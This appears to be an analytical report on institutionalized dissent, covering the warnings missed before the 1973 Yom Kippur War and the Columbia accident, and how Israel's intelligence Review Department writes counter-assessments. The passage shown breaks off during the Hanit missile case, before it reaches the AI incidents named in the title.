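# Institutionalized dissent after warning failures: Israel's devil's-advocate unit, NASA's technical authority, and what AI incidents would need

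## The warnings that failed in 1973 and 2003

Institutionalized dissent is disagreement that an organisation plans for, either by making it somebody's job to object or by giving anyone who objects a fixed route to the people in charge. Organisations have often adopted it after a disaster that someone inside saw coming. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's-advocate unit after the surprise attack of October 1973, and NASA gave its engineers a separate chain of authority after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Companies that build AI face a similar problem when a model does something unexpected and their staff disagree about what it means.

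The people who lost the argument in 1973 and 2003 held a minority warning: a reading of the evidence, held by one person or a few, that danger is greater than the organisation's official view allows. Plenty of minority warnings turn out to be wrong, and an organisation that obeyed all of them would do little else. So it is not much use to judge a mechanism for dissent by whether the dissenters got their way. It is more useful to follow the path of a warning, which has six steps:

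1. Someone raises the warning.
2. Someone records it, in a form that others can read later.
3. It reaches the person with the power to decide.
4. That person answers it, with reasons.
5. The organisation acts on it, if only by ordering a check.
6. Someone reopens it when new evidence arrives.

A mechanism keeps a warning alive if it carries the warning all the way along this path, and sidelines it if the warning stops partway, however politely it was received. Rejecting a warning is different from sidelining it, because a decision-maker can hear a warning, check it, turn it down for stated reasons and still reconsider it when the facts change.

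### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel had the upper hand when the war ended less than three weeks later, but it had suffered 2,689 dead and 7,251 wounded, according to the IDF Archives' *Agranat Committee*.

Israel's defence depended unusually heavily on warning. Four-fifths of the army were reservists, and according to Brookings' *Enigma* the generals needed at least two days' notice to call them up. In 1972 Aman, the Military Intelligence Directorate, had given a written assurance that five or six days' notice was much more likely, but in 1973 it gave a few hours. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones.

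Aman knew the Egyptian army's structure and weapons in detail, and it had the plan of attack. It also had a theory, which Israelis have since called the conception. Much of it came from an excellent source, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser. Marwan told the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that President Sadat would not go to war until he had long-range bombers to hit Israeli airfields and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv. Aman did not think Egypt had reached that point, and it assumed that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so it concluded that war could not be close. The theory had probably been right at first, but during 1972 Sadat dropped his conditions and settled on a limited war under the cover of his air defences. Aman missed the change, and from then on its senior officers could explain away almost any Egyptian activity near the Suez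 Canal as an exercise.

Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov was a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, the headquarters facing Egypt, when the Egyptian army began an exercise on 1 October 1973. That day he wrote a paper on the possibility that Egypt was about to resume fighting, and on 3 October he wrote a second, setting out signs that the exercise was cover for war. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports that many Israeli officers had the same worry, because the Soviet Union, Egypt's backer, had used an exercise to hide its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. But Siman-Tov's direct superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, did not circulate the papers and left their argument out of the command's intelligence report. Aman's leaders learned of them only after the war, during the official inquiry.

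Gedalia was only partly responsible for the failure, because people with far better access were making the same argument higher up and getting no further. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv. He told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Syrian army was in "pre-jump positions" and that he thought Egypt would cooperate with Syria in a war. Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, who ran Aman's Jordan desk, listened from a back room. He then told Aryeh Shalev, head of the Research Department, which wrote Aman's official assessments, that the king's message meant war with Egypt and Syria. According to Brookings, Shalev called Keniezer an "alarmist" and would not hear him out. By 5 October five of the department's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war either certain or highly likely, but the men who controlled the official assessment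 did not. None of the ministers and generals who read Aman's review that day knew that most of these analysts expected war.

The cabinet heard only one assessment, a low probability of war, because only Aman did analysis. The Mossad ran agents but had no authority to challenge the military's estimate, and the argument behind that estimate stayed within Aman. Aman's chief, Major General Eli Zeira, was also the only person who could authorise the use of certain secret listening devices, known as the "special means". Officers begged him to switch them on, but according to The Wilson Quarterly he refused until the morning of the attack and never told his superiors. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff believed that the devices were running and had picked up nothing useful.

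Zeira's defence deserves some respect. Egypt had massed troops along the canal in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973, and no war had followed. He testified that an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it not "as data of war, but as data of a drill" (The Times of Israel, *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*). Calling up the reserves for nothing is expensive, and a government that did it every few months would soon stop believing its own alarms. But his argument gives no way to tell a build-up that leads to war from one that does not. That required looking at what was different this time, as Siman-Tov had tried to do.

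In November 1973 the government appointed a commission of inquiry under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat. The commission's proposals for reform led to the devil's-advocate unit. It blamed the military, especially the intelligence officers, and spared Meir and Dayan. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, calls this verdict strongly biased. He argues that the politicians had their own reasons for waiting, beyond the bad intelligence estimate. In his account, they thought acting on the signs of war would have worse consequences than waiting, especially three weeks before an election, and they were confident that the army could repel an invasion anyway.

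The meeting with Hussein supports Oren's argument. Meir heard the warning from the king and telephoned Dayan about it around midnight. Dayan sent an armoured brigade to the Golan, which doubled the number of tanks there, but he still thought war unlikely. Oren may understate Aman's responsibility, since Zeira's estimate was surely one reason waiting looked safe. Still, if Oren is even half right, a dissenting view could have reached the cabinet and changed nothing. He writes that several assessments instead of one "provide no assurance that decision makers will reach the right conclusions". This problem lies in the fourth and fifth steps of the path, and better delivery of dissenting views does not solve it.

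### Columbia, January 2003

The space shuttle's crew flew in an orbiter attached at launch to a large propellant tank. Foam insulation covered the tank, and pieces of it came off during launch. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece broke away from the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge near the point where the tank held the orbiter, and hit Columbia's left wing. It opened a breach in the heat shield on the wing's leading edge. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven of its crew died. The accident board, in passages carried by Spaceflight Now, identified the breach as the physical cause and held the programme's management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". Its recommendations led NASA to take some technical decisions away from programme managers.

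The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces NASA's design requirements for the shuttle, which prohibited shedding any debris that would endanger the crew or the vehicle. Engineers had specified the heat shield only for impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, a tiny amount of energy. Yet technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles after Columbia's first flight, in 1981, and foam fell on most flights after that, though the orbiters kept landing safely. The first known loss of a large piece of foam from the left bipod ramp was in 1983. Managers declared the problem closed once technicians had repaired the orbiter, and the paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the cause. By the early 1990s staff were treating foam loss as a "turnaround" issue, to be repaired between flights.

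The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the rules as normal because nothing bad has yet followed from it. The physicist Richard Feynman objected to the same way of thinking after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. He found that managers had taken earlier flights with eroded seals as proof that erosion was tolerable, and wrote that erosion "was not something from which safety can be inferred". Zeira's reasoning about the fourth drill was somewhat similar, although there was no rule to break.

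NASA had one more chance to break the habit before Columbia flew. In October 2002 a chunk of ramp foam about a foot long came off another shuttle and gouged the insulation on a booster. The group that reviewed launch film recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had classed every earlier ramp loss they knew of that way, but the programme's control board declined and asked the tank's managers to find the cause by 5 December. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's flight.

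On 31 October managers held the flight readiness review for the next mission, where responsible officials state whether it is ready to fly. They accepted a case for flying that relied on foam not yet having done dangerous damage. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the same area would not shed foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted seven foam losses from that area in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, about one in ten.

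This warning got much further than Siman-Tov's. The film reviewers raised it in the proper meeting and managers answered it. It failed at the fifth step, action, because managers ordered an inquiry instead of applying the stricter label, and the inquiry did not delay any launch. Schedule pressure may have contributed. NASA's leaders badly wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. There was no sixth step either, because NASA had a procedure for revising a hazard analysis when engineers changed a design, but not when something went wrong in flight.

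The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw the strike on film. NASA's case study of the accident (NASA, 2011) records that no one had ever seen such a large strike so late in the ascent, and that no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers and their managers therefore asked three times for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Bob Page, who chaired the film reviewers, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site, on 17 January. On 21 January a contractor's manager telephoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. The third request came that afternoon from Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, on behalf of the Debris Assessment Team, the group analysing the strike. He e-mailed his superiors in the engineering department to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

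The team had good reason to beg. Its software for predicting tile damage, called Crater, was based on tests with debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result, partly because the program had exaggerated damage in those small-scale tests and partly because it did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. Their judgment may have been reasonable, but it was a guess, and how much it mattered depended on exactly where the foam had hit.

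Hale and Austin both called the military, and on 22 January planning for the pictures began. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight, heard of this and asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no, and NASA withdrew the request within ninety minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and she has since said that she did not know its members wanted pictures. The team's choice of route was partly to blame. Rocha had gone through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers took the request for an engineer's wish and not an operational need. The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, which it only partly was. Its co-chair had learned that managers would seek images only for a "mandatory" need, and the engineers could hardly prove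 such a need without the images. Like Siman-Tov's warning, this one was not properly delivered, though the failure was messier, since a version of it reached Ham without the names or the reasons.

Rocha wrote another e-mail that day, calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warning that severe damage in the wrong place "could present potentially grave hazards". He reminded his readers of the NASA safety posters that urged staff to speak up. He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day an official in mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own channels, and Rocha turned her down because he thought the programme's managers would have to agree first. Rocha withheld his own warning, whereas Gedalia had suppressed someone else's, so a rule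 against suppressing other people's reports would not have helped him.

On 24 January so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some stood in the hallway. The team reported that its analysis showed no threat to safety but was full of uncertainties. An hour later a manager, Don McCormack, summarised the findings aloud for the Mission Management Team, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham's questions were about the conclusion. She asked whether it meant no burn-through, and so only a repair after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked whether any engineers disagreed, and the official minutes, which Ham signed, do not mention the foam.

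*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the accident board's judgement that management "displayed no interest in understanding a problem and its implications". The e-mails the board published suggest something slightly different and, I think, worse: managers understood the danger quite well but did not connect it with the pictures they had just turned down. Two days before that meeting, Ham had asked whether foam was too light to do dangerous damage. Austin replied "NO" and listed the leading-edge panels among the critical areas.

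The people who first raised the warning had also become less firm about it. On 26 January, after the contractor's analysts told him that they trusted their results, Rocha reported that there was no safety issue. He still complained that Ham had left the meeting wrongly believing the work was finished, and most of the engineers still wanted pictures. On 29 January the Defense Department's offer to take them came up again at NASA headquarters. William Readdy, the head of space flight, accepted on condition that the work had low priority and did not interfere with the mission, because the Mission Management Team had already found no safety issue. Nobody took the pictures. Ham had argued that they would be pointless, since the crew could do nothing about any damage they showed, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew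 home.

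## How Israel's Review Department writes a counter-assessment

After the 1973 war, Israel made three changes to avoid relying on a single view of intelligence. Other agencies began writing their own assessments, Aman set up a Review Department to argue against Aman's estimates, and any Aman analyst could write a "different opinion" paper disputing his own department's conclusions.

Sources differ on how much of this the Agranat Commission asked for. The fullest account of the department is *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), a Hebrew book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to Aman's internal documents. Published by Maarachot, the Israeli army's publishing house, it treats all three remedies as conclusions of the commission that Israel put into practice. Yosef Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) credits the commission with a different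 proposal, an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. This adviser would have coordinated Aman, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, and presented their unified opinion. Kuperwasser, who ran Aman's Research Division until 2006, describes the competing assessments as something the army and the agencies arranged after the war, and the other two remedies as Aman's own tools.

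The post of adviser never became established, because the three agencies made clear that they would isolate anyone who held it and prime ministers did not want a go-between. Israel therefore had more assessments but no one whose job was to compare them.

Competition between the agencies was also limited. The army told its regional commands to write analyses that would compete with Aman's, and the Mossad, the Shin Bet and the Foreign Ministry set up research departments. But according to Kuperwasser, only Aman had the means to assemble a complete picture. In *Aspects of the Relations between the Research Bodies of the Intelligence Community* (1999), the State Comptroller of Israel found that nobody had clearly defined how Aman and the three civilian bodies should divide the work. The Comptroller also found that most subjects the government needed did get some coverage, but coverage by one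 agency does not give ministers a second opinion.

The "different opinion" paper was meant for analysts like those in Aman who expected war in October 1973 but could not get that view into the official assessment. Kuperwasser writes that senior officers do not criticise anyone who uses it, and quotes Aman's slogan, "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action." He concedes that analysts seldom use it, perhaps because the official assessment already includes their views.

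That explanation may be too comfortable. In *Review through Four Stories*, a chapter of the same book, three former Review Department officers, Even, Kashi and Israel, examine the argument that preceded Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000. They found no personal dissent by any analyst in the Research Division, apart from papers Shlomo Kashi himself wrote before he took over the department. Some of the silent analysts may simply have agreed with the official view. But permission to dissent is a weak remedy if hardly anyone uses it. Rodney Rocha needed no one's permission to send his second e-mail about Columbia, but he never sent it.

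### A small department inside Aman

The Review Department's staff disagree because it is their job, so the department does not wait for an analyst to come forward. This report calls that assigned dissent, as opposed to held dissent, in which a person objects because he believes the objection. A few officers regularly criticise the assessments of a much larger organisation, and they also write papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. This arrangement is less dramatic than the one an Israeli agent describes in a well-known zombie film, where the tenth adviser must argue the opposite when the other nine agree.

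The Review Department's papers go directly to the office of Aman's head and to all major decision-makers, according to Kuperwasser. This matters for delivery, the third step of a warning's path, because the head of the Research Division cannot block a paper as Siman-Tov's superior could in 1973, when he kept Siman-Tov's papers from leaving Southern Command. Kuperwasser adds that the staff are very experienced officers whom the analysts respect. But the department's heads have typically been colonels, outranked by the Research Division's heads, who are brigadier generals, and by Aman's chief, a major general.

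The department is small by all accounts, though few sources give a figure. Its staff can consult Aman's files, and Kashi once searched the databases himself for signs that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had anti-ship missiles. But they cannot read everything. In *Review in the Information Age*, another chapter of the book, Treger cites a 2010 measurement at one collection unit, where staff had processed less than 1 per cent of the items in the databases and passed less than 1 per cent of those on to analysts. A reviewer can therefore test a particular suspicion against the raw material, but has little hope of going over everything the analysts saw, let alone the material that never reached them.

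Reviewers have also tended to come in only when an assessment is nearly finished. Treger thinks this will become a bigger problem as algorithms do more of the sorting. Her example is a program trained to predict terrorist attacks from the records of people arrested for terrorism. It may learn that an arrest is a strong sign of a coming attack, when often the attack came first. A reviewer who sees only the finished assessment would probably miss this, so Treger wants the department to work closer to what she calls the production floor.

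According to Kobi Michael's review of the book, *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), published by the Israeli security institute INSS, Tamir Hayman more recently decided, while head of Aman, to make the department a civilian body. Civilians who don't depend on the army for promotion may find it easier to write unwelcome papers. But the department stayed within Aman, and the decision did not give reviewers more time or better access to the evidence.

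### Facts or the broad picture

Sternberg and colleagues describe the Review Department's method as three decisions that the reviewer makes anew for each task, rather than as a set of techniques. The department does check assumptions, compare hypotheses and imagine other futures, but any good analyst is supposed to do the same.

The reviewer first decides whether to argue from the evidence or from the broad picture. Arguing from the evidence assumes that there is a fact to discover. An enemy preparing to attack must gather troops, ready its weapons, move fuel and food, open roads and perhaps get a foreign patron's consent, and an intelligence officer can look for signs of each. Arguing from the broad picture, an approach that became influential in Israel in the early 2000s, starts from how officers frame the whole situation. In this view, intelligence helps a government shape events, and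 an officer cannot describe the enemy without considering the part played by Israel's own actions and beliefs.

Yossi Ben-Ari, a former senior Aman officer, took the first route when he reviewed the causes of the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Aman's leaders maintained that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat had deliberately started it. Ben-Ari spent about a month alone in a room, searching all the intelligence for proof that Arafat had ordered attacks or started the uprising. He found none and concluded that the official claim was unjustified. Sternberg and colleagues do not say whether he was right, and they acknowledge that there may have been evidence Israel did not collect.

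A search like Ben-Ari's works best when the official view includes a claim that evidence could support or undermine. It would have been less useful in 1973, because Aman could have explained away one more sign of war as easily as the rest, and a reviewer would have had to challenge the conception itself.

### Four ways to stand against the official view

The second decision is what stance to take toward the official view. Sternberg and colleagues draw four stances from a 2017 article by two of the department's officers and compare them roughly as follows.

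| Stance | Relation to the official view | Direction of the argument | Product | Main quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed thesis | Opposite | From the general claim to the details | A complete thesis | Imagination |
| Parallel assessment | Independent | From the details to a general claim | A complete thesis | Rigour |
| Alternative question | Different | From the general claim to the details | A complete thesis | Imagination |
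| Peer review | A closer look at the same argument | From the details to a general claim | A list of observations | Rigour |

The department is best known for the reversed thesis. Its officers call this *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more reasonable", and they set it out in a formal document called an ipcha paper. Suppose the Research Division judges that Hamas, the armed Palestinian movement in Gaza, does not intend to start a round of fighting next summer. The writer of the ipcha paper will state that Hamas does intend to, gather every observation, assumption and argument that supports this, and leave out whatever contradicts it. The decision-maker gets both complete cases and chooses between them.

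The writer does not have to believe the case he argues. Sternberg and colleagues compare him to a lawyer who makes the best argument for a client and leaves the verdict to the judge. The counter-assessment tests the official view. Even and colleagues explain that if Aman finds the opposite case reasonable, something is wrong with the probability it gave the official assessment, and it should re-examine that assessment.

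The comparison with a court makes the method look a little stronger than it is. A judge has to rule and give reasons, but a minister can ignore both papers. The minister also knows that the writer left out the contrary evidence on purpose, and may discount the paper for that reason. An exact reversal also keeps the terms of the original. The Hamas paper would argue that a deliberate attack will come next summer, so it might not cover an attack in the autumn or a war that neither side had planned. Ipcha papers are rare, according to Even and colleagues, who think the rarity gives the papers more weight. The method's limits may be part of the reason the department writes so few.

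A parallel assessment avoids some of these problems because the reviewers go through the same intelligence as the analysts and write down what they actually think. If both reach the same conclusion, the decision-maker can be more confident in it, and if they differ, everyone knows which points to examine. But the reviewers need to know the material almost as well as the specialists do, and a small department can manage that on only a few subjects at a time.

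With an alternative question, the reviewer asks something that the analysts have not asked, rather than reversing or retracing the official line. He may be looking for scattered knowledge that nobody in the organisation has put together, or for a gap in information that nobody has noticed. Peer review is the most modest of the four. The reviewer marks the strong, weak and unclear points of an argument, as a referee does for an academic journal, and does not have to claim that its conclusion is wrong.

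### Why a vague assessment cannot be reversed

An ipcha paper always opens with what the officers call the *mistabra* paragraph, a short statement of the reasoning that currently prevails in Aman. This may be the most useful part of the exercise. In September 1973, an officer writing this paragraph would have had to write down the conception that Egypt would not go to war until it had the bombers and missiles it wanted. The obvious next step would have been to ask whether President Sadat still insisted on those weapons, and by then he did not.

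The paragraph is often hard to write because official assessments are seldom precise enough. Sternberg and colleagues give the example of an assessment that the likelihood of war has risen because of the risk of miscalculation. This could describe a rise from 2 to 4 per cent or from 40 to 80. The opposite statement, that the likelihood has not risen, is no more informative, since it fits both a country on the brink of war and one at peace. Without a claim about whether war will come, a reviewer has nothing to reverse.

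The mention of miscalculation makes matters worse by putting part of the responsibility on Israel's own behaviour. If war breaks out, the analysts can say they had called it more likely, and if it does not, they can say they never called it certain, or even that their warning prevented it by making Israel more careful. Analysts sometimes write like this because the situation is complicated, and sometimes because they are afraid of being wrong.

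Reviewers can find a definite claim to challenge in three ways. They can take one from a clearly written document or a decision-maker's question. They can piece one together from the minutes of discussions, presentations and conversations. Or they can borrow one from the press, academics, a sister agency or foreign diplomats, if it seems to match the mood inside Aman. With the second and third ways, the analysts can reply that they never made the claim. Former heads of the department have said that the claim a review starts from matters more than anything else in the review.

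### Provoking the analysts or working with them

The reviewer also has to decide what to publish, how much of it, and in what way. At its most combative, the department collects tips in the corridors, consults outside experts and retired officers, and publishes without warning the analysts. Sternberg and colleagues see some merit in this, because analysts who expect an attack on their work may take more care over it, and a shock can raise doubts that a polite note would not.

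But the reviewers depend on the analysts they shock, both for much of what they know and for invitations to the meetings where assessments take shape. If the analysts shut them out, the reviewers' papers come late and miss what others have already said or done, which gives the analysts a good reason to dismiss them.

In the cooperative approach, the reviewer writes papers jointly, takes commissions from intelligence officers, circulates interim findings and shows the conclusions to the person under review before publication. Analysts then feel less personally attacked and may adopt a criticism without resisting. But a large and confident research organisation starts to influence the reviewer, who finds it harder to be blunt with people he works with every week.

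Sternberg and colleagues recommend a middle way, which is sensible but gives little guidance. They also rightly count it as hidden influence when analysts adopt a criticism without saying so, and this may be the department's most common kind of success. But it leaves no record of who disagreed or why, so nobody can reopen the disagreement when new evidence arrives.

The department needs the same kind of judgement in deciding how much to write. Reviewers who keep criticising one subject begin to look biased, those who write about everything make their work carry less weight, and a department that publishes too little can be forgotten. Some department heads also wanted to review military operations and intelligence collection, but they struggled to show that they had the expertise. Sternberg and colleagues advise taking on such work sparingly, and only when a superior asks for it.

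### Whether the department should answer to Aman's head

A colonel who criticises a brigadier general's division needs protection, which here comes from the head of Aman. According to INSS, the book found that the more Aman's chief trusted the department's head, the more effective the department was. This is a judgement of how a series of chiefs behaved, not a measured correlation, but it is easy to believe.

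The department's dependence on the trust of Aman's chief is also the most worrying thing about the design, because the department matters most when the chief is confident and wrong. Had the department existed in 1973, it would have depended on the trust of Eli Zeira, then Aman's chief. It could still have sent its papers directly to ministers, but Zeira would have told any minister who asked him about them that they were alarmist.

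Sternberg and colleagues therefore ask whether the department should move to the national level, with its position set in law. Experience so far is discouraging. INSS describes failed attempts to set up review inside the Mossad and the Shin Bet, and to create a joint body for the whole intelligence community. The prime minister's adviser also failed, but largely because the agencies could threaten to exclude him, which is weak evidence against a body with a legal right to see the material. An outside body would be safer from Aman's chief, but Aman's analysts would have less reason to talk to it, so it could easily end up ill-informed. The Hamas attack of October 2023 has made the question pressing again, and in June 2025 the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* took up the wider issue of how Israel should divide responsibility for warning of war.

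### Does Aman need the department at all?

Many people in Israeli intelligence doubt that the department is worth having, including heads of the research bodies it reviews. Yossi Baidatz, who followed Kuperwasser as head of the Research Division, has said the department's one great success was its dissent over the withdrawal from Lebanon.

Sternberg and colleagues answer that a culture of review requires an institution of review. They argue that people protect their egos, and that analysts have more reason than most to do so because their intellect is central to who they are. Since people can't be relied on to find their own blind spots, someone else must have the job of looking, and the paper compares the department to a car's side mirror. It also cites the Catholic Church, which for nearly 400 years, until 1983, had an official devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints. In the next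 two decades, they write, the Church recognised more saints than in the previous two thousand years. The increase at best suggests that the office had been an effective check, since a Church that wanted more saints had good reason to abolish it.

The strongest evidence against their motto comes from their own book. In 2006 a group of analysts persuaded a sceptical Aman to take seriously the possibility that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, which it was. Even and colleagues present this as a model of critical thinking but admit that the Review Department contributed little. The analysts challenged the accepted view themselves, though they may have learned something from working in an organisation that had kept such a department for three decades.

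As for Baidatz's complaint, Even and colleagues think the department should not be judged by how often it was right. They say that if it were regularly more accurate than the Research Division, Aman should replace the division with it. In their view, the department costs so little that being right a few times justifies the expense. Its real purpose is to change how senior officers and analysts think.

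Judging the department by its influence on people's thinking is reasonable up to a point, because it is deliberately given the weaker side and can't be expected to win every argument. But a department that failed completely could still claim to have had that influence. A record of what happened to each paper would be harder to fake. It would show whether the analysts answered the paper's argument, whether anyone ordered a check, and whether anyone went back to the paper when the facts changed.

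## What became of the department's dissents before 2023

Two of the Review Department's dissents before 2023 are well documented, one about Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000 and the other about an anti-ship missile that hit an Israeli warship in 2006. Both accounts come largely from the department's own officers. Even, Kashi and Israel, whose chapter Maarachot published, warn that each of their stories is one side's testimony, not a full inquiry. Other writers confirm parts of these accounts but dispute what they prove.

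### The withdrawal from Lebanon

In the 1990s Israel held a strip of southern Lebanon, the security zone, with the help of an allied militia, the South Lebanon Army. Its losses there were becoming hard to justify. In February 1997, 73 soldiers died when two helicopters taking them to Lebanon collided. In September, 12 Israeli soldiers died after a naval commando force ran into a Hezbollah ambush. Most generals still opposed leaving without a peace agreement with Syria, which dominated Lebanon. Aman expected Hezbollah to follow the army to the border and attack Israel itself, causing more casualties.

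Shmuel Even, then head of the Review Department, argued the opposite in an ipcha paper on 27 March 1998. He predicted that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, "at least in the coming years". He argued that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted Israel out for years, and that large attacks inside Israel might bring its army back. The Shi'ites of southern Lebanon, who supported Hezbollah, wanted to rebuild, he wrote. Syria hoped Washington would stop seeing it as a sponsor of terrorism, and it had to expect Israel to retaliate on Syrian soil.

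On 13 May 1999, shortly before the election that made Ehud Barak prime minister, the department stated flatly in a second ipcha paper that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border after a unilateral withdrawal. The paper's author, Even, had been assigned to dissent, but he also believed what he wrote. Aman's leaders discussed both papers in a series of meetings and rejected them. They had a serious counterargument, that a withdrawal would be Hezbollah's greatest achievement and that Palestinians would try to copy it.

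Shlomo Kashi took over the department in November 1999 and continued the dissent with papers in February, April and May 2000. Like Even, he expected a quieter border after an Israeli withdrawal, but their reasons conflicted. Whereas Even had described the withdrawal as a prize that Hezbollah would be careful not to lose, Kashi described it as a disaster that Hezbollah would try to prevent. *Israel's Days of Glory Have Ended* (Van Houcke, 2020) reproduces a Haaretz article in which Kashi recalls telling colleagues that withdrawal would cost Hezbollah its reason to exist.

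The difference mattered in May 2000, when Hezbollah stepped up its attacks. Aman thought Hezbollah wanted to make Israel's withdrawal look like a humiliating defeat. Kashi thought it wanted to delay or stop the withdrawal, and wrote a paper saying so. Even and colleagues found no recorded reply to it. The attacks fitted either explanation. Ynetnews' *Secrets behind Israel's historic withdrawal from Lebanon* gives some support to Kashi's explanation, at least for Syria. It reports that the Syrians feared losing the justification for their own presence in Lebanon and tried to sabotage the withdrawal with a new territorial claim.

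### A hearing in the prime minister's office

Barak was more receptive to the department's papers. Based on what his military secretary and intelligence aide told them, Even and colleagues write that the papers were well received in the prime minister's office and helped him in discussions. Amos Gilboa, a former head of Aman's research arm who had access to the official records, writes that Barak referred to Kashi's paper. Raphael Bouchnik-Chen, a retired Aman analyst, suggests in the BESA Center's *The Intelligence Dimension of the IDF's Flight from South Lebanon* (2020) that Barak may have accepted the department's assessment over the official one.

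That probably gives the department too much credit. Barak had promised on 1 March 1999 to leave Lebanon within a year of forming a government, more than two months before the second ipcha paper and eight months before Kashi took over. According to Gilboa's research, summarised in the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Intelligence and Decision Making*, Barak made the basic decisions without consulting Aman, and Aman wrote its first assessment of leaving without an agreement only after he had decided to do so. If that is right, Even had spent much of his time arguing against a view that Aman had not yet set out in full.

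On 27 February 2000 Aman's chief, Amos Malka, protested in a letter to Barak that nobody had asked Aman for an assessment before the government discussed the withdrawal. Malka wrote that Barak was free to contradict the assessment, "but it is inappropriate to prevent its delivery". Malka was speaking for the majority, not for a dissent. A prime minister who has already decided can use an ipcha paper to support his decision and keep the official assessment out of the discussion. Malka later addressed a cabinet meeting, where one minister shouted at him.

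Officers raised the dissent, recorded it, delivered it and reopened it several times, and Aman answered the first two papers. The policy changed because voters elected a man who had promised to change it, so the dissent may not have caused the decision it favoured.

### What the years after 2000 prove

The Israeli army left southern Lebanon on 24 May 2000, six weeks ahead of schedule, because the South Lebanon Army was collapsing. It suffered no casualties during the withdrawal. Hezbollah then attacked across the border less, and mostly at the Shebaa Farms, a small disputed area beside the Golan Heights. But it abducted Israeli soldiers there in October 2000, and its capture of two more soldiers in July 2006 started a war.

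Even's first paper was roughly right in predicting fewer attacks for a few years. The second paper was too sweeping, and Hezbollah contradicted it within five months, unless one excludes the Shebaa Farms from the northern border.

Aman did better than the department's account implies. On 3 March 2000 it assessed that most attacks would fall on military targets along the border fence. Amos Gilad, who ran the Research Division, thought there might be a few quiet months before Hezbollah began attacks on the border, abroad and deep inside Israel. In his study, Gilboa credits Aman with foreseeing that Hezbollah would take over the south, build up a force to deter Israel, and treat the Shebaa Farms as a legitimate target. Aman also foresaw that the withdrawal might encourage Palestinian violence. Gilboa faults it for somewhat exaggerating the danger and for paying too little attention to what might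 restrain Hezbollah.

One of those restraints was international legitimacy, which makes both predictions harder to judge. Aman and the department had argued about a withdrawal without any agreement, but Barak withdrew to a line that he asked the United Nations to confirm under a 1978 Security Council resolution. Uri Lubrani, who coordinated Israel's activities in Lebanon, and his deputy had proposed the idea. Withdrawing to that line weakened Hezbollah's claim to be fighting an occupation. Nobody can say how much of the later quiet came from this and how much from the interests Even had listed.

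The 2006 war is even harder to count for or against the department. Even and colleagues attribute it to a miscalculation by Hezbollah, whereas Bouchnik-Chen thinks the withdrawal left Israel worse off, because Hezbollah filled the abandoned zone with fortifications and rockets. He also complains that nobody in Israeli intelligence considered whether Hezbollah was deceiving Israel about its aims. He offers no proof of deception, but the complaint is fair to make about a devil's advocate. The department itself assumed that Hezbollah would behave mainly as a Lebanese organisation that had to please Lebanese voters and villagers, and nobody had the job of arguing against that assumption.

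The paper was about the next few years, so the war does not refute it. But anyone deciding whether to withdraw also needed to know what Hezbollah might do with ten years of quiet, which they could not learn from a count of attacks.

### The missile that hit the Hanit

In April 2003 Kashi lectured on a course for naval intelligence officers. He wanted to teach them to start with a hypothesis and then look for evidence, instead of waiting to form one from the evidence. The class chose to ask whether Hezbollah had weapons designed for use against the Israeli navy. The accepted answer was that it had nothing better than artillery fired roughly toward the sea.

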